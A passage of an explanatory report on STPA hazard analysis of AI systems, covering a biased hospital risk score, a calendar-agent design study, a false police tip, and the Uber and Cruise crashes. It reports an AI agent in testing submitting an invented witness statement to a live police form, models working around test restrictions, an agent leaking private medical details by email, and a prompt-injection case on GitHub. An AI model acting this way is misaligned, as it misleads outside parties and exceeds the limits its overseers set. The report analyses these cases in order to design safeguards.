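Walsh and Schulker suggest alternatives to automatic enrolment. The software could give doctors a recommendation, a score or a list of risk factors, or it could audit decisions that doctors made themselves. They add that these alternatives would work only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

The hospital already had something like the first of these, since doctors reviewed many of the patients and influenced who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how much difference this made by comparing actual enrolment with four simulated rules:

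| How the hospital chooses patients | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions overall | 29.2% |

The researchers conclude that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias. But they report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference between actual and random enrolment, so even that correction could easily be due to chance. The doctors could have done much better without changing the score, by choosing the sickest patients at each score level.

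The data don't show why the doctors didn't. They may have trusted the score, as Walsh and Schulker believe, or underestimated the same patients for reasons unrelated to it. Eligibility rules, which the simulations left out, may also have limited their choices.

The review's design would have limited even an unbiased doctor. The hospital prompted doctors to consider only patients above the 55th percentile, so a sick patient with a lower score was unlikely to be considered. The doctors also received information from health records and insurance claims, and the score was based on claims too. Denise's missed appointments would have made her look healthier in both the records and the claims.

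Wong and Pawlicki call this a common-cause failure. In their example, a radiotherapy clinic adds a second physicist to check treatment plans but is so busy that both physicists miss the same item. They also note that when a second safeguard stops an error, people seldom notice that the first one failed. If Denise's doctor had enrolled her despite a low score, she would have got her place, but the engineers would have learned nothing unless somebody recorded the decision and told them.

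A reviewer is more useful when they have information the model lacks. The hospital could have shown doctors recent blood pressure and blood sugar readings, or asked them to assess a random sample of patients below the 55th percentile. The sample would also have provided the missing feedback, though it would have taken some of the doctors' time.

### One hundred incidents

Walsh and Schulker also reviewed 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database in which an AI system caused or nearly caused tangible harm. They identified seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were injury or death and damage to property, mostly from AI in vehicles and other mobile machines but also from software that supports medical decisions. These losses often occurred because the system failed to keep a minimum distance from something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common,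 mainly where software supported decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The hazard in those cases was usually that the system imposed a penalty or withheld a benefit.

They conclude that none of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions, scenarios and remedies may be. This is partly because STPA's rules keep components and causes out of the hazard, so a well-written hazard could hardly mention AI. The finding is still useful to a hospital, which can start from hazards it already knows, such as a patient going without care, before choosing any software.

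The review can't establish how common each hazard is, because the database contains only publicly known incidents that somebody submitted. The database's information about causes is even weaker. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident, and propose that experts infer the likely technical causes. For the care-management score, an automated classification in the database lists "AI" as the main cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the disparity to the choice of cost only because they had the software's inputs, outputs and training objective, which outside researchers rarely get.

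## Tool-using agents in two cases, a calendar assistant and a false police tip

The care-management score could affect patients only once the hospital acted on it. Developers now often run a language model as an agent, meaning a program carries out what the model writes, sometimes before any person has read it. In a design study from January 2026, an agent emails colleagues a true statement that its user wanted to keep private. In an incident from July 2026, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, but no detective saw the tip.

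### How text becomes an action

A language model produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a program that gives it a list of tools, such as a web search, a database or an email account. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, the program runs the tool. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. In each round the model plans and may call a tool, and the tool's result becomes part of the model's input for the next round.

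In STPA's terms, the tool's results are feedback and the model's calls to it are control actions. Someone can check the sentence "The meeting has moved to 3 pm" in a draft before it is sent, but if the model writes it in a request to send an email, it reaches the recipient unchecked. Tool access therefore lets the model's errors, and some of its correct statements, do harm directly, even though the model is no less accurate. This makes access one of the conditions for the hazard, and developers can grant or remove it without changing the model.

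Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read a calendar and send email can send a private entry to a stranger, which neither tool could do alone. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which an agent followed planted instructions, read private files and published their contents. They also say that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, makes it easy to add tools whose interactions nobody has foreseen.

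### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues analyse a hypothetical agent that resolves scheduling conflicts whenever its user edits her calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` reads the calendar, `update_event` changes an entry, and `send_email` sends a message.

The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease from noon to one the next day, when she already has a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and she agrees. It moves the meeting and sends the people affected an email that discloses details of the appointment.

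The email is accurate. The user approved only the change of time that led to it, and nobody asked her what the email should say.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the opening steps of STPA to find such problems in advance. They list the stakeholders, including people who never use the agent, such as Bob. They write down what each one values, turn each value into a loss, look for behaviour that could cause the loss, and decide which losses are important enough to address.

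| | User | Other attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | REQ1: Notification emails contain only the essential details of the event, and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises it | REQ2: Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees |

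Doshi and colleagues do not draw a control structure or work through the four types of unsafe control action (UCA), as Leveson and Thomas's handbook requires. Those steps would have shown that neither of their requirements prevents the agent from moving a high-priority meeting by mistake, a risk they mention themselves. In their example the agent asks before moving the meeting, but neither requirement makes it ask.

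### From requirements to rules a program can enforce

Doshi and colleagues translate both requirements into specifications about tool calls, which a separate program can check before each call takes effect. They do this because a model given the requirements in its instructions might interpret them differently each time, and nobody could verify that it would always comply.

Under **SPEC1**, the data-flow rule, the details of an event are private from anyone not attending it. Information derived from other information is at least as private as its source. An email must not contain anything private from its recipient. The user can confirm or change what counts as private.

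This rule can be written in symbols. Let A(e) be the people attending event e, and let S(x) be the set of events from which the agent derived a piece of text x. Unless the user has authorised an exception, the agent may send x to a recipient r only if

r ∈ A(e) for every e in S(x)

Bob is attending the meeting but not the medical appointment. The program therefore blocks an email to him that draws on both.

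The rule applies whether or not anyone recognises that the appointment is sensitive. Developers could instead have a second language model screen outgoing emails, but it would have to infer the sensitivity from the appointment's title, and might miss an entry titled only "Clinic". It might also block harmless messages. Doshi and colleagues argue that such screening improves reliability but does not guarantee safety, since a persistent attacker may need to get past it only once.

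S(x) is the difficult part of the formula. Everything the tools return goes into the model's context and can influence what it writes next. Strictly, even "The meeting has moved to 3 pm" derives partly from the appointment, because the appointment is why the agent moved the meeting. Bob can also infer that the user is busy at noon. Unless someone decides that revealing this much is acceptable, the agent can't tell him anything.

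**SPEC2, the ordering rule.** Each call to `update_event` must be directly followed by one call to `send_email` for every attendee.

The checking program enforces the two specifications in four ways:

| Tier | What the program does | Use in the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses a call or flow of data | Keeps private data out of emails |
| Mustlist | Requires a call | Makes the agent email every attendee after a change |
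| Allowlist | Permits a call without asking the user | Lets the first notification to each attendee go out |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Finds out whether an email may include private information |

These tiers can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest a cautious policy that blocks all emails once the agent has called `list_events`. This would protect the appointment, but the agent has to list the events to find a scheduling conflict, so it could never send the notifications that the mustlist requires. They also suggest a more flexible policy that removes unrelated events from the model's context before it writes the email, so that it can't disclose the appointment.

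They also suggest asking for confirmation only when an email goes outside the company. On its own, this safeguard would have failed in their example because Bob is a colleague.

Even if the program enforces both specifications perfectly, some unsafe actions remain:

| Unsafe action by the agent | Requirement that covers it | Specification that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails Bob private details of the appointment | REQ1 | SPEC1 |
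| Moves the meeting without emailing Bob | REQ2 | SPEC2 |
| Emails Bob after he has already gone to the meeting | REQ2 | None |
| Emails Bob the wrong new time | REQ2, on a generous reading | None |
| Moves a meeting that had to take place at noon | None | None |

SPEC2 allows a late email because it controls only the order of the calls, while REQ2 requires the email "promptly". If the program protects the user's privacy by asking her to confirm the wording, and she has gone to lunch, waiting for her confirmation could make the email an hour late even if it is the next call.

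### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested the design with Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Their Alloy model contains the tools, the messages and the steps the agent can take, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They express each hazardous flow as a condition that is true or false at a given moment. For example, `private_leak` is true if private data reaches a tool not authorised to receive it.

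Alloy's analyser then searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a fixed size, for one that makes the condition true. With three tools and ten calls, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible orders of calls, even before counting the different messages, which is too many for a person to check.

Without the policies, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data leaked into an email. With the policies and confirmation steps, it found none. It also found that the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants safely, which matters because a policy that blocked every call would also prevent every leak.

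The check proves that no leak can occur in the Alloy model within the size limit, but Doshi and colleagues do not report that limit. A leak that needs a longer sequence of calls could still exist, though the one in their example takes only three, in which the agent lists the events, updates one and sends an email.

The proof applies to a real agent only if the labels are correct. If someone labels the appointment "public", or adds Bob to it by mistake, `private_leak` stays false while Bob reads about the treatment. MCP currently offers only minimal, optional labels, and its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its outputs are verified. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a question to the user. They expect that a company can trust the labels on its own tools, but say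 tools from an open market would need further measures, such as certification.

The real program must also intercept every call, as the Alloy model assumes. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built that program and described it as their next step. The Alloy model also treats a flow as safe once the user confirms it, whether or not she read the question. Doshi and colleagues warn elsewhere that frequent prompts teach people to approve without thinking. They hope to avoid this by asking only when a decision could lead to a loss, but had not yet measured whether that works.

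This is a proof about a design, and there is no evidence yet from its use. It is still useful because it narrows the developer's task to getting the attendee lists, the labels and the checking program right, rather than relying on the model to withhold every kind of secret.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, submitted the tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, at 11.27 pm on 18 July 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips.

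The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to make contact. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of a perpetrator, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

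The tip was marked as spam, and officials did not explain why, according to ABC News. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the police unit that would have vetted it, and that the police found no sign of a breach of their systems.

Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

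The discovery came from a review of transcripts, the records of what the model did in each test. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests, which were not meant to have internet access. Anthropic later widened it to tests where the model was meant to have access, and looked for the most severe incidents first. The company did not publish how many transcripts it reviewed or how many incidents it found, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such incidents happen.

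Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. A police statement reported by Fortune gives some outside support for that assessment of the tip. The police said they had found the submission in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

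The police say Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. The company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour.

### A reconstruction of the control structure

These accounts describe events, not a hazard analysis. The control structure here is a reconstruction from them:

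| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test designers | Set the task and instructions; give the model access to live sites | Transcripts, in which nobody found the tip for 72 days |
| The agent | Fills in and submits forms | The contents of the page |
| The police website | Forwards a tip or marks it as spam | The tip, without a name or contact details |
| Police staff | Vet tips and investigate | None in this case, because the tip never reached them |

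Anthropic controlled the test but not the police website. If the system boundary includes only what Anthropic controlled, a suitable hazard is that the test process sends invented information to a real service whose staff may act on it. Possible losses include wasted police time, suspicion of an innocent person and false hope for the victim's family.

By that definition, the hazard occurred as soon as the model submitted the form. The spam marking was part of the environment, and STPA requires analysts to assume worst-case conditions in the environment. The police similarly said that their safeguards had limited the impact but did not make the incident less serious. In an analysis of the police department's own system, a more natural hazard would be that detectives receive a fabricated statement and can't tell it from a genuine one, which did not happen here.

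The unsafe control action is that the agent submits an invented statement through a live form when people may act on it. The task partly explains this, because testing a form requires filling it in, and testers routinely invent names and messages. Anthropic, quoted by Bot Mutiny, said the model appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though further analysis could change that view. The same text would have been ordinary test data on a copy of the page on Anthropic's own servers.

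The test designers had also chosen the pages at random, so they couldn't know which forms the model would find. Their list of prohibited actions included destructive submissions, but a polite message to the police doesn't look destructive unless one considers how the police might respond.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation does not fit the tip well, because the instructions did not forbid the submission. Training a model to respect restrictions would not help where nobody had written one. Training could still make a model more likely to recognise that it should not submit example content to a murder inquiry.

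None of the accounts mentions anyone confirming the submission before it went out, and probably nobody was available to do so during an automated test late at night. Even if staff had been on hand, people asked to confirm every form on every random page would soon approve them out of habit. Doshi and colleagues' blocklist is a better fit because it lets the model read any page but send data only to sites that the testers run.

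A label for the whole tool would be too coarse to enforce this, because a web browser both reads and sends data. The checking program would have to evaluate each request separately. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general task, and a test on random webpages is about as general as a task can be. The blocklist is practical here only because the test did not need real submissions, whereas an agent booking a flight for a customer has to submit a form.

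The transcripts gave useful feedback for the next test, but it came too late to stop this tip. Only a check before submission could have done that. If the tip had reached a detective, he could have spent weeks looking for the supposed witness before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

Marking the tip as spam also hid the problem. No detective read it, so nobody complained, and Anthropic lost one possible warning that its test had gone wrong. Wong and Pawlicki describe the same effect in radiotherapy. A complaint might not have reached Anthropic anyway, since the tip had no contact details.

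Anthropic then took at least nine days to tell the police. It says it told them as soon as it finished its technical review. It could have sent a provisional warning sooner, because the police needed little more than the date and the page to find the tip in their records.

Suspending internet access removes one condition for the hazard from every internal evaluation, whatever the model writes. Rijo notes that Anthropic enables access in some tests to grade the model on real-world tasks, so the suspension limits that grading. It also doesn't apply to agents that customers run on live websites. Anthropic has built software that blocked all the reported cases in the company's own tests, but the developers already knew those cases, so the result doesn't show how much else the software would catch.

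### A true email and a false tip

The calendar agent's true email caused a loss, while the false tip caused little beyond some work for the police and embarrassment for Anthropic. The two cases can't be used to compare how dangerous true and false statements are, because Doshi and colleagues made up the email and its consequences, and the tip could have done far more harm if it had reached a detective. But they do show that the accuracy of an agent's message isn't enough to judge its danger.

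The hazard in each case depended on the recipient. The same email would have disclosed nothing if the agent had sent it to the user's own address, and the same tip would have misled nobody if the model had submitted it to a practice website. Neither change alters the wording, so the accuracy stays the same.

The results are less consistent if the accuracy changes and the recipient stays the same. A false excuse about a dentist would have kept the treatment private but deceived Bob, and leaving out the reason would have avoided both problems. In Philadelphia, a truthful note that the form contained an automated test would still have been a nuisance, but no detective would have followed it up. The falsehood therefore mattered once the message could reach someone who might believe it.

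The email also differs from the care-management score, which was accurate about cost when the hospital needed to know about illness. The email covered the right subject accurately but went to the wrong person.

A rule requiring the agent to write only true statements would have allowed the email. It would have stopped the tip, but also stopped the model from typing an invented name into a practice form. Rules about tools and recipients would have stopped both messages without anyone having to check whether they were true.

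Such rules are less useful when the recipient is entitled to the message and the agent is required to send it. An agent that moves the meeting to three o'clock but tells Bob it is at four still satisfies both of Doshi and colleagues' specifications. The specifications also don't prevent the agent from telling the user that it has notified Bob about a change when it has not. The wrong time, at least, is simple to prevent, because the correct time is already in the call to `update_event`. A program can copy it from there into a fixed template, so the language model never has to write it.

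## Two driverless-car crashes that followed classification errors

A program can hold an agent's email until someone checks it, but driving software has a few seconds at most, so the effect of an error depends on how soon the software corrects it and what the car does in the meantime. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the software in an Uber test car misclassified a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car hit and killed her. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

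The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Tempe crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash to a fraction of a second. The evidence on the San Francisco crash is less independent. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from the same documents and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favorably as possible.

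### Tempe: a label that kept changing

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, at night, on a road with street lights. Its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software then classified her as follows:

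| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
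| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it could assume that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would move along with the traffic. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road from left to right.

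Uber also had not designed its software to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software assigned these pedestrians no goal, and it had to keep labelling them as pedestrians while it measured their movement before it could predict that they would cross. A single correct label midway through this sequence would probably not have helped.

The label "bicycle" was nearly right, since the pedestrian was pushing one. With that same label, the system predicted her path incorrectly 2.5 seconds before impact and correctly 1.2 seconds before. The accuracy of the label was therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the predicted path, which the car's steering and braking depended on.

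### Why the car did not brake

When the object first appeared to be partly in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around it. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. Three rules then determined what it did:

1. It held back braking for one second, to give itself time to confirm the hazard and look for another path, or to give the operator time to take over.
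2. After that second, it could brake no harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), and it could increase the braking no faster than 5 m/s³.
3. If braking within those limits could not prevent the collision, it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. It would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

A car travelling at speed v with a constant deceleration a needs a distance d to stop:

d = v² / 2a

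When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 27 metres to stop, but the recorded speeds imply that it had only about 22. The software therefore waited a second and sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The three rules have to be judged together, because removing the one-second wait would not have been enough. If the software had started braking immediately, even though it couldn't prevent the collision, the second rule would still have made the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, which is longer than the time left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed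 to a little over 20 mph.

For the software, the UCA is:

> The driving software does not brake hard when a person is in the car's path and hard braking would prevent the collision or reduce its speed [the car does not keep a safe distance from a person].

The unsafe control action (UCA) doesn't include the object's label. "Bicycle" was an adequate label by the time the software recognised the emergency, because the car should avoid hitting a bicycle too.

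Uber included the wait because it was worried about false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for no reason. Hard braking is also an unsafe control action if another vehicle is close behind. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking. Uber removed the wait after the Tempe crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

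### Designs in which the errors would have mattered less

The Volvo came from the factory with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

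In Volvo's simulation, emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore came from what each system did after recognising the emergency. Slowing the car was enough, because it gave the woman time to walk clear. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research got a similar result on a test track, where a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

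Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In the simulation, it identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided the crash. The simulation can't show whether keeping the past positions would have been enough, because the new software also classified her correctly. It seems likely that a car that kept them would have predicted her path sooner, even with the wrong labels.

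The operator could also have kept all of these errors from causing harm. She had a clear view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before.

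The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one in autumn 2017. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

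Even with an attentive operator, the one-second wait would have been a weak safeguard. The software gave no signal when the wait began, so the wait did not help an operator who had not already noticed the danger. It was also too short for an operator to respond unless they had started reacting before the software recognised an emergency. According to research cited in Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash, attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night.

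### San Francisco: a frontal collision classified as a side impact

At about 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, the Cruise robotaxi was crossing an intersection with nobody on board, beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.78 seconds after she landed in its lane.

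The robotaxi's front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after it had first hit her.

Cruise had designed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay in place after some collisions, and to pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic after others. The choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred, which the software inferred from the last recorded position of the other object. The woman was so close to the front of the car, and so low, that the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over.

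The software also classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently in the last second or so before the car hit her. Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the software chose its response as if every object other than a vehicle were a person. Cruise's design had no similar protection against an error about where the person was.

The car's movement after it stopped also depended on a second error, in the software's map. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, so pulling over should have required no movement. But the map misplaced the edge of that lane, and the car moved to reach a better position. With a correct map, the mistake about the side impact might have done no harm on that street, but it would still have been dangerous on a street where the car was in an inner lane.

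The car stopped dragging her because her body's resistance made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software had not detected that anyone was there, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

### When pulling over is the safe response

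The full unsafe control action is:

> The driving software commands the car to pull over after a collision when a person is under the car [the car moves while a person is trapped beneath it].

The last part of the context makes the command unsafe. In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 of its driving systems, the company explains that its cars pull over after many collisions to reduce risk and disruption. Whether that is safer than staying still depends on the situation:

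| Situation after the collision | If the car pulls over | If the car stays where it is |
|---|---|---|
| A person is under the car | It drags the person | Rescuers can reach the person |
| Another car has scraped its side, nobody is on foot nearby, and fast traffic is approaching | It gets out of the way | Another vehicle may hit it |
| The software has lost track of a person who was just in front of it | It may drag the person | It blocks the lane until someone can check |

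A rule that the car must never move after a collision would therefore create a different unsafe control action, in which the car stays in fast traffic when it could safely leave. If the software mistakes a side impact for a frontal one, the car stays where it is. That may cause only a traffic jam on a slow city street, but it could cause a second crash on a faster road.

The third row matters most for the San Francisco crash, because the software had recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her. Engineers call a manoeuvre like the pull-over a fallback to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term refers only to a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath the car.

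Koopman also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them reported seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV". By then the car was already pulling over. A wait of even ten seconds would have given them a chance to prevent this, and would have had little downside on a 25 mph street at night. The wait might still have failed, because the remote team at first described the crash as a minor collision.

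Cruise responded with a software update that, according to the recall report, would have kept the car still on 2 October. The company estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by then, so at that rate the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Road testing on that scale could easily have missed the problem, but an analyst who asked when pulling over would be unsafe might have found it without any driving.

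### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the moments before the robotaxi hit the woman. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time only if it had requested braking by then. Exponent concludes that the collision may not have been avoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman emphasises that stopping was physically possible, and that the car did not send a braking command until about half a second after she landed.

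Exponent is closer to the truth on the narrow question, since the robotaxi could have stopped in time only by reacting the instant she landed. But it had already tracked the woman as she stopped in the next lane. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would hit each other. If the robotaxi had slowed down then, it would have had a better chance of stopping in time, or would at least have hit her at a lower speed.

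One accurate prediction in this sequence still reduced the margin of safety. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the software predicted that she would leave it before the car arrived. She did, but the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in it. Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. If she had turned back, the car would have had less time to react. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, also investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after reports of incidents that included two in which cars encroached on people in crosswalks.

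Feedback also failed one level up, between Cruise and its regulators. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, but in most of those meetings Cruise relied on a video, which played badly over poor internet connections, and did not mention the dragging aloud. Its first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, so regulators had incomplete information about cars whose permits and safety they controlled. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of an intent to mislead.

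### Hazards without a malfunction

In both cars, the equipment worked as its designers had intended. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. The car industry has a separate standard for this kind of hazard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems.

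The central term in ISO 21448 is **functional insufficiency**. It means either that the designers' specification was inadequate or that the technology could not perform well enough. An insufficiency may have no effect for millions of miles, until a triggering condition, which is some feature of the driving situation, leads to hazardous behaviour. Koopman cites the standard in connection with the Cruise crash. Its terms could describe both crashes in this way:

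| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | No provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk; past positions discarded when the label changed | A pull-over after a side impact without first checking for people under the car |
| Inadequate performance | Inconsistent labels for a woman pushing a bicycle | Poor lidar coverage close to the front of the car |
| Triggering condition | A woman pushing a bicycle across the road between intersections | A person low on the ground, directly in front of the car |

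The map error in San Francisco is harder to classify, since a lane edge in the wrong position looks more like an ordinary mistake than a limit of the technology. Analysts also can't tell from the categories alone which insufficiencies are dangerous. Poor lidar coverage near the bumper would matter much less in a car that always waited for a person to check before it moved again, and inconsistent labels would matter less in a car that kept a record of where an object had been. Analysts have to trace how each insufficiency could lead, through the car's response, to a loss, and STPA's loss scenarios are designed for this.

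Developers of driverless cars already use STPA in this way. Waymo, another robotaxi company, judges in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that STPA may be better than traditional methods at finding dangerous interactions, whether they come from a failure or a deficiency in the intended function. *UniSTPA* (2025) reports that Khastgir and colleagues extended STPA to generate test scenarios for the same purpose.

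Published analyses of the crashes themselves are scarcer. A report from the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, applies several accident models, including CAST, to the Tempe crash, but it came out before the NTSB's final report. The journal version, *Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019), recommends a different method for road collisions, combining AcciMap, which charts the contributing causes at every level from the road up to government, with a map of the people and organisations involved. There seems to be no published CAST analysis of the San Francisco crash, though Koopman's paper covers much of what one would include, from the sensors to the company's dealings with regulators.

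Future crashes may be harder to reconstruct. Investigators could trace the Tempe crash from label to path to braking because Uber's software recorded each separately. Some newer cars use an end-to-end design, in which one learned model turns sensor data into a driving plan or commands, and such a model does not have to produce a label that investigators could check. According to *UniSTPA*, most STPA studies of automated driving have focused on particular modules of conventional systems, and comprehensive analyses of end-to-end systems are still lacking.

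## Where hazard analyses of machine-learning systems go wrong

Unlike the people who reconstructed the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, analysts who work before anything has gone wrong don't know which accident they have to explain. They can choose unhelpful hazards, or choose good ones and overlook how those hazards could arise. There is little evidence on how often this happens, and much of it comes from slide decks about single projects, several of them written by people who helped develop STPA.

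### How many false alarms are too many

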